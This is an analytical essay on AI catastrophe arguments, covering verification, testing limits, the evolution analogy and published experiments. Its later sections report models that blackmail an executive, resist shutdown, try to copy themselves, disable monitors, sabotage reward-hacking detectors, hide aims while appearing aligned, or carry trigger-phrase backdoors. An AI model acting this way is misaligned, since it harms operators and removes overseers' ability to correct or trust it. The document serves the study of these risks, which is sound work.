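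The weakness of formal verification is its reliance on a model of the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance spacecraft, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the spacecraft would land safely or that a faulty transistor wouldn't ruin the mission. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that formal verification only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the model matches the world.

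Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. Suppose the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step. A plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps is then safe in reality with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step is an hour and ε is 1 in 10,000, the plan has at least a 99.8 per cent chance of being safe for a day, but over a year the guaranteed probability falls to about 42 per cent. To reach 99 per cent for a year, ε would have to be about 1 in 870,000. Short guarantees are therefore much easier to obtain, and an operator could require a new proof every day. The formula also requires a trustworthy value for ε, which people can get only by comparing the model with the real river.

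*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, adds that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model of the river can give a correct upper limit on tomorrow's flow without predicting the flow itself. Engineers can also monitor the real system and hand control to a simpler backup if events depart from the model. For example, the AGI might be allowed to raise the lake only to a level from which the backup could still drain it safely. This is a good answer where mistakes show up early and people can reverse them, but it helps less if an AI could give someone dangerous knowledge, which nobody can take back.

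People are harder to model than physical systems such as rivers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things that people might do and proving that the AI is safe in every case. But if the list is long enough to include everything a person might do after hearing a piece of advice, hardly any advice will be provably safe. A shorter list makes proofs easier, but people may do things that aren't on it.

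Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, an accurate model of the world must be possible. That may be true, but humans might be unable to check the model inside the AI. An attacker also needs only a model good enough for one plan to work, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the machine might try.

ARIA, a British government research agency, funds work on this approach. ARIA (2025) explained that it had dropped the second phase of the programme's machine-learning strand because it expected ordinary commercial AI to provide many of the necessary abilities soon. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. These are sensible places to start, since people designed the software and chips and can describe them far more exactly than a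 river or a crowd. Success there would be useful but would leave the objection about the world model largely unanswered.

### What testing can show

Without a proof, developers rely mainly on tests. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests can find faults, and they can give a limited guarantee when they find none.

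Suppose an AI passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of passing them all would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this rate the 95 per cent upper bound, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. But at 3 failures in 10,000 uses, an AI used 10 million times a day would fail 3,000 times a day.

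| Independent tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures allowed per day in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

Most of these failures might be trivial, such as a wrong date. But if a single failure could release a dangerous virus, even one a day would be far too many. To lower the bound to one a year, the developers would need about 11 billion tests without a failure.

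Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, and say its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles. This is a little generous, because a car that failed once in a million miles on average would still have about a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without a failure. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about three per million miles.

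The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If 10,000 test questions are only slight variations on 100, the developers may learn little more from them than from the original 100. Conditions can also change after the tests, for example if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars.

An AI that can recognise a test is a more serious problem, because it may behave differently outside the test, as Ofria's digital organisms did. Someone could also plant a fault that appears only in response to a secret phrase. Researchers have shown how to hide such a phrase so well that finding it would be as hard as breaking a code. In either case, more tests of the same kind would help very little, and engineers would need to understand how the system works inside or limit the damage it could do.

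### What machines need to keep running

The systems theorist Forrest Landry goes further and argues that no AGI able to sustain itself could stay safe for people in the long run, however kind its original goals. Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from him, has presented it to AI safety researchers under the name "substrate-needs convergence". It runs roughly as follows:

1. A self-sustaining AGI would consist of a huge amount of machinery that makes, repairs and replaces its own parts.
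2. These parts would affect their surroundings in countless ways, and some of the effects would happen to help similar parts last longer or multiply.
3. Parts with such effects would become more common, whether or not the AGI intended it.
4. The conditions that suit machinery differ from those that suit people. Making chips requires extreme heat and toxic chemicals, for example, and water and oxygen corrode metal.
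5. The AGI could detect and correct only a small fraction of these effects, while selection would act on all of them.
6. Over time, the machinery would therefore make the Earth unfit for people.

Hendrycks's argument is about competition between AI systems, but this one could apply to a single AGI with no rivals, and it doesn't require the AGI to want power or resources. For example, a factory that leaks a chemical that happens to protect its pipes would last longer than one that doesn't, even if nobody noticed the leak.

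The fifth step is the weakest. A control system may not have to track every effect if it can block the few that matter. A human body has about 30 trillion cells, and any cell that multiplies faster than its neighbours has an advantage over them. The body usually suppresses such cells for decades without tracking every molecule. Whales have many times more cells than people but don't get correspondingly more cancer, so better control can keep up with more parts. Landry and Ellen could reply that cancer still kills millions of people a year, and that one failure among the machines might kill everyone.

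Critics have also pointed out that a culture can resist a material incentive for a long time. Most Hindus in India have refused to eat cows for many centuries, although beef is nutritious. An AGI might similarly have a lasting aversion to pollution. Ellen answers that a few thousand years is short by evolutionary standards, and that people and cows need much the same air, water and temperature, whereas people and machines don't.

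An AGI could also use several safeguards at once. Suppose a million harmful changes arise every day and each has to get past five independent safeguards, each of which misses 1 in 1,000. A harmful change would then get through about once in 2.7 million years. But if one in a million of these changes disables all five safeguards together, a harmful change would get through about once a day. Ellen expects this second kind of failure, because learning machinery keeps changing in ways that the designers of its safeguards didn't foresee.

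Landry and Ellen identify a pressure that friendly goals might not remove, but they don't show that it must prevail. The outcome depends on how strong the pressure is and how well the machinery can correct itself. They give no figures for either, so nobody can tell whether the harm would take decades or millions of years. The argument also doesn't apply while machines depend on people to make their parts, so it is a reason to be wary of building machinery that can make its own.

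### Why a lack of proof isn't evidence of danger

Alfonseca and colleagues note that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war. People use their phones anyway, because long experience suggests that this won't happen. Rice's theorem applies to phone apps and word processors as well as to AGI. It holds whether AGI is kind or hostile, so it gives no reason to expect one over the other.

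The bound from testing is the highest failure rate that the tests haven't ruled out, not an estimate of the actual rate. In the example above, an AI that passes 10,000 tests could fail up to 3,000 times a day, but it might also never fail. Anyone who thinks an AGI would probably be dangerous needs other evidence, such as evidence about its goals or how similar systems have behaved.

Without a proof, developers can't rely on a checker to certify an AGI before release. People trust their phones because they have experience with them, but no one has such experience with AGI yet. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, which could adapt in ways that ordinary software can't.

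### Precaution and the burden of proof

Drexler thinks people who expect dangerous drives should have to prove their case, while Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to prove that powerful systems are safe. These demands are compatible because they concern different questions. In the debate over whether AGI would be dangerous, both sides need evidence. When a company asks to release a particular system, it makes sense for the company to provide the evidence, since it knows most about the system and will profit from it. A drug company likewise has to test a new medicine even if nobody has shown that the medicine is harmful.

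Müller and colleagues base their appeal to precaution on the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. But they go further than the declaration by arguing that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts regard as possible, since some experts think AI could cause human society to collapse.

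Boudry objects that this kind of precaution leaves out the harm of going without a technology. He argues that fear of nuclear power led countries to burn more fossil fuel, and that the resulting air pollution killed tens of thousands of people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of rare blood clots, although the disease caused many more clots than the vaccine did.

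A rule based on the worst outcome can also give contradictory advice. Good first feared that people would die out without an ultraintelligent machine, and later that they would die out because of one. Both fears were within the range of expert opinion, but the first is a reason to build the machine quickly and the second is a reason to stop building it. To choose between them, people have to consider how likely each outcome is.

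People who agree on the risk from AGI could still disagree about whether to delay it, because they may count its benefits over different periods. Suppose AGI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that ends its benefits for good, and would otherwise bring the same benefits every year. If those benefits would last 1,000 years, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 percentage point. If people count only the next 100 years, the delay isn't worthwhile even if it removes the danger completely, because 90 years of certain benefits are worth less than a 95 per cent chance of 100 years. A sick person who hopes that AGI will find a cure might reasonably care about a much shorter period.

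Boudry accepts some precaution. He notes that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, accepts something like an "anti-catastrophe principle" for terrible and irreversible dangers. Boudry grants that if the experts who expect catastrophe are right, even immortality wouldn't be worth the risk. But he doubts they are the right experts, because he thinks knowing how to build neural networks doesn't qualify someone to judge what it takes for a system to have goals. He wants biologists and psychologists to have more influence on the debate. That is fair, but it doesn't clearly favour his side, because two of the three people he is arguing with are evolutionary biologists.

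### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. In late 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15 per cent of those invited took part. In one question, it asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to about 16 per cent.

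Other participants estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people were unable to control advanced AI. This narrower event can't be more likely, yet the median answer was higher, at 10 per cent. The answers are evidently rough impressions that depend on the wording. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of participants put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more, though about two thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026, so the 2023 figures may no longer represent what researchers think.

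Specialist forecasters have given much lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together experts on various global risks and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, while the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged. The superforecasters' skill at predicting events a year or two away may not extend to an event that has never happened, but experts who chose to study a danger may also be more inclined than others to believe in it.

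Some of the disagreement may come from people not knowing the arguments. In a 2025 paper, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about these ideas might make them worry more, or people who find the danger implausible may not read about it.

These figures show that many of the people who build AI think a catastrophe is unlikely but far from impossible, although they don't measure the risk in the way that crash records measure the risk of flying. Even a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable in other kinds of engineering. Engineers would not get permission to fill a dam if they thought it had that chance of destroying the towns below it.

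## What human evolution shows about training AI

Yudkowsky puts the risk far higher than most of the experts in these surveys, and human evolution is one of his main reasons. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superhuman AI built with present methods would almost certainly wipe out humanity. They treat evolution as a precedent for training, since natural selection "trained" our ancestors to spread their genes, but people ended up wanting other things. This part of their case doesn't require AI systems to compete or evolve.

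### Nuts, sugar and sucralose

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares start with squirrels. A squirrel hides nuts because it has an urge to, and it may not know that they will feed it in winter. The urge is crude, and in a few studies squirrels lost more than 70 per cent of the nuts they had hidden. A squirrel that understood winter could do better, but its ancestors had to survive many winters before such a brain could evolve, so selection favoured the urge.

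Human tastes developed in a similar way. Our ancestors had to eat long before anyone understood nutrition, and those who enjoyed sweet things got more energy and left more children. Once people understood chemistry, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Contraception likewise lets people have sex without reproducing. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that someone who knew only the rules of natural selection could hardly have predicted sucralose or the peacock's tail.

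Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from gradient descent, the method that adjusts an LLM's weights during training. It strengthens whatever raises the score, even if the developers intended something else. When raters reward helpful answers, the goals "help the user" and "make the user say you helped" fit the data equally well. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is how chatbots acquired an urge to flatter, much as squirrels acquired an urge to hide nuts. A more powerful AI would have options that never came up in training. It might drug people to make them express happiness, or pursue something as remote from human welfare as sucralose is from sugar.

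The analogy matches the parts of one process to the parts of the other, but each match is imperfect:

| Human evolution | Training an LLM | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Selection acts on whole organisms, while gradient descent calculates an adjustment for every weight |
| Genome | Weights | A genome guides the growth of a brain that then learns, while the weights are the network itself |
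| Fitness | Training score | Developers choose the score and can change it |
| Ancestral environment | Training text and tasks | Developers can add situations that worry them |
| Modern environment, with sucralose and contraception | Use after release, perhaps with much more power | People keep learning, while most models' weights stay fixed until the developers train them again |

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some of these differences make matters worse. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, which would fit into 750 megabytes. The weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, stored at two bytes each, take up about 810 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to lying, so genes for real honesty were a simpler way to produce people who seemed honest. Our ancestors also had to seem honest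 before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. An LLM has room for a huge number of conversational patterns, so it could learn to sound like a friend without being one.

This makes their use of evolution rather one-sided. They treat people's indifference to their genes as a warning about AI, but say AI is too different from people to share their honesty and kindness. They could answer that both points support the conclusion that nobody can foresee what a blind search will produce. But if the result depends so heavily on the details of the search, the result of one search is weak evidence about the result of another.

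### Eight billion people

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Cannell, 2023) denies that evolution failed. Cannell measures success by how many copies of human genes exist, and estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical species of great ape. He adds that if intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, we might expect to find ruins left by other intelligent species that died out, such as dinosaurs that built cities. The absence of such ruins isn't strong evidence, though, because we know of no other species that became intelligent enough to fail in this way.

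Readers replied that natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to the population's size. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5 per cent more offspring than their neighbours but harms the group, so that once everyone carries it, everyone has half as many offspring as before. The gene still spreads to the whole population, which may then die out.

Humans look much less successful by this standard. In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm banks pay their donors, whereas a man who wanted above all to spread his genes would pay the sperm bank. Most tyrants didn't use their power to have thousands of children, and birth rates in many countries have fallen sharply within one or two generations. One of Cannell's readers expects selection to correct this decline, because people who want large families will pass on that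 desire, but that would take many generations.

For the argument about AI, what people care about may matter more than how evolutionary success is defined. Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, imagines an offer to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as widely as possible. Hardly anyone would accept. He thinks it should be uncontroversial that people don't aim at fitness, and an evolutionary psychologist who commented on the post agreed, saying the field had rejected the opposite view in the late 1980s. Soares separates this from a more disputed claim, that an AI that valued goodness only as people value fitness would not create a good future.

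Yudkowsky and Soares support the disputed claim with another thought experiment, in which a medical treatment replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery that prevents every disease. They expect that most parents would eventually want the treatment, even though it would destroy the genes that parental love evolved to spread.

The parents in this story abandon their genes, but their children are healthy and loved. If an AI cared about people as these parents care about their children, people would have little reason to mind that its care had begun as a by-product of training. But the by-product might be something other than care, and we can't tell from human history how likely that is.

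### Learning within a lifetime

Pope (2023) argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the analogy between human evolution and AI training compares the wrong processes. Selection shaped the human genome, which lays out the brain and its reward circuits. People then learn their values as those circuits respond to experience. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in 20 years, while selection changes gene frequencies only once in that time. Pope thinks training an AI is much more like this learning than like evolution, because each training step directly changes the network that will act.

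He also rejects the idea that evolution trained people in one environment and then released them into another. A person who loves ice cream has usually eaten it and learned from the pleasure. On this view, ancient and modern humans are like two copies of an untrained network that went through different training, rather than one trained system that behaved well until its surroundings changed.

Pope also uses his figures to argue against the "sharp left turn" in his title, the prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while its good behaviour fails to keep up. People who expect this often cite the speed of human progress compared with evolution. Pope attributes that speed to culture. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but culture let humans pass some of it on. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns survives, culture advances about 100,000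 times faster than genes do. Developers don't train a model for billions of steps and then throw away everything it has learned, so he sees no similar gain available to AI. He accepts that AI could still improve quickly by other means, such as doing AI research.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard would rule out almost every argument from precedent, since the causes are never exactly the same. That is a fair reply to anyone who says evolution can teach us nothing about AI. But a precedent is weaker evidence when its outcome depended on something the new case lacks, and Pope has identified one such difference.

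Yudkowsky and Soares's core argument doesn't depend on the disputed parts of the analogy. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, Sotala distinguishes a weak version of the argument from a stronger one and accepts the weak one. In the weak version, training a system on human values will produce whatever most simply matches those values in the training data, which may not be the values themselves. Learning within a lifetime can go wrong in the same way. For example, rewarding a child for good marks may teach the child to love learning or to copy classmates' answers.

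### What developers can correct

Developers can shape an AI's motives in ways that natural selection couldn't shape ours. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope points out that our ancestors had no ice cream, so selection couldn't penalise a taste for it. Developers can penalise an AI for wanting the wrong things. The AI also learns about human values directly from its training data, whereas our ancestors never encountered the concept of genetic fitness. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to breeding, and Boudry and Friederich similarly compare AI development to domestication.

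Developers can only correct faults they notice in time, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's flattery. A fault that appears only once an AI is powerful enough to ignore its developers is much harder to correct. Developers could simulate that situation to test for the fault, but the AI may recognise the simulation.

Other critics doubt that the argument is testable. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy instead of evidence and offer no theory that data could contradict. In his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Robin Hanson paraphrases the book as claiming that knowing how a mind was formed tells us little about what it will want in new conditions. If this is true, it also applies to our own descendants, whose conditions will be new.

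Human evolution shows that a process can reward one thing and produce minds that want another, so a similar mismatch is possible in AI. But it doesn't show that a mismatch is likely or that it would be large enough to be deadly. Researchers have to train models and examine them to find out how often training goes wrong and in what direction.

### Bad code and bad character

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the researchers classed about 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and it chose leading Nazis as dinner party guests. The original GPT-4o gave no such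 answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed beforehand, the rate was about 6 per cent.

Two variations on the experiment help explain the result. In one, the code was just as flawed, but the users said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. This training produced almost no misaligned answers, so the flawed code can't have been enough by itself. In the other, the assistant wrote flawed code only when the request contained a certain phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers mainly when that phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have missed the problem.

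Other researchers soon found the same effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. In the version of the original study that *Nature* published in January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported rates of up to about 50 per cent for a newer model.

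Some questions bring out the effect far more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it reads a question, before giving it any narrow training. These activations helped to predict how well aligned the model's answers to each question would be after the training. The researchers also tried different training schedules, hoping to find one that taught the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, but had no clear success.

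These results support Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that developers can get something they never trained for. But the models behaved like villains from human history and fiction, which doesn't fit the prediction that what developers get will be alien.

### A model that learned to cheat

Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples on purpose. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by researchers at Anthropic, described an experiment closer to ordinary training in November 2025. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests might make the program exit early with a signal that everything passed.

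The researchers gave a model documents that described such tricks. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks on which they knew the tricks would work. At about the point in training when the model learned to cheat, it also began to show more of other kinds of misbehaviour on a range of tests, although nobody had rewarded it for them. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, half its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

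Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training based on conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in some tasks where it worked as an agent. A much simpler remedy was more effective. During training, the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated as much as before, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

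Evolution has no equivalent of this remedy, because nobody can stop a trait from spreading by telling animals what it means. In this experiment, the same rewarded behaviour had very different effects depending on how the instructions described it. But developers have to know that cheating is possible before they can permit it, and they still end up with a model that cheats. The experiment also doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, since the researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks where those tricks worked.

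### Characters learned from text

One explanation for why a habit of writing bad code can make a model praise Nazis is that LLMs learn to play characters. To predict a novel or an argument on an internet forum, a model has to infer what kind of person is speaking and what that person would say next. Further training then makes it respond as one particular character, the helpful assistant. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic set out this account in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). It resembles Heylighen's reason for expecting ethical answers by default, but it allows for bad characters as well as good ones.

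On this account, each training example is also evidence about who the assistant is. Suppose a model starts out 99 per cent confident that the assistant is decent and gives a 1 per cent chance that it is malicious. A malicious assistant would slip a hidden flaw into half its programs, while a decent one would make such a mistake in 1 program out of 100. After one flawed program, the probability that the assistant is malicious is

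(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

After two examples, the probability is about 96 per cent. If the user had asked for flawed code for a class, both kinds of assistant would have supplied it, and the probability would have stayed at 1 per cent. Permission to cheat has the same effect, because a decent assistant might also cheat if told to. These numbers are invented, and an LLM doesn't perform this calculation explicitly, but they illustrate how a few thousand examples of one fault could change so much of a model's other behaviour.

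*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, found some evidence for this inside a model. A pattern of activity became stronger after training on bad answers. In ordinary text, the pattern was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in a normal model made the answers worse, and weakening it in a misaligned model made them better. Training on a few hundred good examples also restored most of the model's good behaviour. Natural selection can't do this kind of inspection and repair, though the researchers knew the model was misaligned before they looked.

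Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the same account in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He criticises people who assume that an AI will pursue one narrow goal with perfect consistency. In his view, models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text, and later training mostly selects among them. He still worries that a model might imitate the many stories in which machines rebel, or take a moral idea to an extreme and decide, for example, that people deserve to die because they eat animals. It might also develop a personality that would be called paranoid or violent in a human.

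If this account is right, evolved human motives could reach AI second-hand, through writing full of fear of death and desire for status, but also of affection, guilt and loyalty. A model playing a character who is afraid to die might try to avoid being switched off, even though it has no survival instinct of its own and nobody programmed one.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a model acquires human motives by learning to predict what people say. They point out that a model can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk, and argue that it can likewise imitate friendliness without being friendly. This is a good reason not to trust a model's kind words. But the argument applies equally to fear and ambition, so anyone who uses it to dismiss the idea that models inherit human kindness should also doubt that they inherit harmful human motives.

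Marks, Lindsey and Olah leave open how much of a model's behaviour the account explains. At one extreme, the network only simulates characters, and any goals belong to the character. At the other, the network has its own aims and uses the assistant as a mask. Good behaviour by the assistant would be much better evidence of safety in the first case. The experiments on emergent misalignment fit the idea that the network plays characters well, but most used short periods of further training. Long periods of reinforcement learning, which rewards results however the model gets them, might produce habits that no human character has.

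Researchers can test more directly whether motives come from the text by changing the text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained several models of nearly 7 billion weights from scratch, varying how much of the training text described AI behaving well or badly. More documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often, while more documents about well-behaved AI reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent. This is good evidence that models pick up expectations about how an AI behaves, but the models were small, and the study varied what people had written about machines, not what people had written about themselves. Nobody has removed the fear of death from human writing to see whether a model trained on the rest would still resist being switched off. If it did, the resistance would probably come from its goals, as in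 Russell's example of the robot and the coffee.

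## What AI systems do when their aims or survival are at stake

An LLM might resist being switched off because of stories in its training data, the task it is doing or some motive of its own. To find out which, researchers have put models in situations where someone is about to stop or replace them. They have also run models in simulated worlds where they can starve, and asked them to choose between their own interests and other people's. In 2026, the first serious incidents outside the laboratory provided a different kind of evidence.

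### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a test of 16 models from several companies. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026), each model had an ordinary business task in a fictional company and could read the company's email. It could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down later that day. Several models, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The highest reported blackmail rate was 96% (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*).

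The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options, and said they hadn't seen such behaviour in real use. The inbox also contained a secret affair and a deadline, which would suggest blackmail to anyone familiar with thrillers. The rates therefore show that models could find blackmail and use it, but are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would.

Two other findings make the test harder to dismiss. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone made them do it less often but did not stop it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that models also blackmailed more often when they treated the situation as real in their written reasoning than when they treated it as a test.

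Anthropic also tried a version in which the model had no explicit goal and the emails said its replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Others doubted that the replacement had the same priorities, and some stated that self-preservation was critical. The researchers suspected that the blackmail came from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

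AI systems may pressure people even without being threatened. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* discusses a later study by Gomez in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 used sensitive information to pressure people. Nothing threatened the models or their goals, so a wish to survive can't explain those cases.

The 2025 rates no longer describe the newest models. According to Chin, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it had cut the blackmail rate in its test from 65 to 19 per cent by training Claude on safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI. More recent Claude models have blackmail rates at or close to zero on the original test. This is progress, but the test had become famous by then, so newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it and recognised it.

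Anthropic also found four other kinds of bad behaviour in tests of agents, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. Chin concludes that training removed the blackmail but left the underlying motive, which will lead to other bad behaviour. That motive may explain the tampering, but a model that helps a user commit fraud may just be too obedient, so the four behaviours could come from several different faults.

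### Switching off in the middle of a task

In an experiment published in December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave OpenAI's o1 model a strongly worded goal and let it find messages saying that its developers would soon replace it. In about 2 per cent of trials, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement. In a related test, it tried to disable the system that monitored it in about 5 per cent of trials, but in less than 1 per cent when the goal was not strongly worded. Apollo was testing what o1 could do rather than what it usually does. The drop suggests that much of the behaviour depended on how the goal was worded.

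Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler experiment. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the full version, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of mathematical problems. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

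Instructions greatly affected how often the models resisted shutdown. When the user told them to allow it, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the user said the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task, and to 2 per cent when the user said it took priority over all other instructions.

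Chin gives a much higher figure, about 90 per cent, for Grok 4 under a strengthened instruction. Palisade varied both the position and the wording of the instruction, so the two figures may come from different versions of the test. Even at 2 per cent, an operator who shut down 1,000 such agents could expect about 20 to resist.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the instructions were simply unclear. The user had asked the model to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop it from finishing them. They rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version about 1,000 times:

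| What the model knew | Trials in which it complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It should allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown comes before everything else, and how to do it | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| No clear instruction, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

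The first two rates look low partly because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even looking around the file system first. They also read the model's reasoning. When it failed to comply, the reasoning mentioned needing to finish the problems or save its work, and often included speculation that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. The clarified instructions worked equally well on o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini.

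These results are good evidence against a strong survival drive in those models. Such a drive should have made the threat of deletion matter, and should have been active after the work was done as well as before. But as the section on testing shows, 1,000 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. The researchers also didn't claim that their wording would work elsewhere.

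Palisade's researchers mostly agree that the models were trying to finish the task. People still disagree about whether this is reassuring. Some argue that if clear instructions can stop the resistance, operators can give them, and better models should understand them better. Others reply that resisting shutdown to finish a task is what instrumental convergence predicts, and that instructions, like the penalty in Russell's coffee example, can't cover kinds of interference nobody has thought of.

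Thorstad thinks the tests offer little support for fears of catastrophe. They involved no serious harm, they used a single task, and most of the trouble after clear instructions came from Grok 4. He is right that a model that carries on with its mathematics might still stop if continuing would kill people. But the Grok 4 result also shows that companies using similar methods can produce models that behave very differently, so good behavior in 12 models would give little assurance about a thirteenth.

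Palisade has since tested a robot. According to Chin, an instruction to allow shutdown again reduced the resistance but didn't end it. The robot's resistance looked much like that of the programs solving mathematical problems, so having a body that can break doesn't seem to explain it.

### Agents that need energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put LLMs in a situation closer to an animal's. Their agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and an agent that ran out died. Agents could find food, share energy, reproduce using 150 units, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions explained these rules but set no goal.

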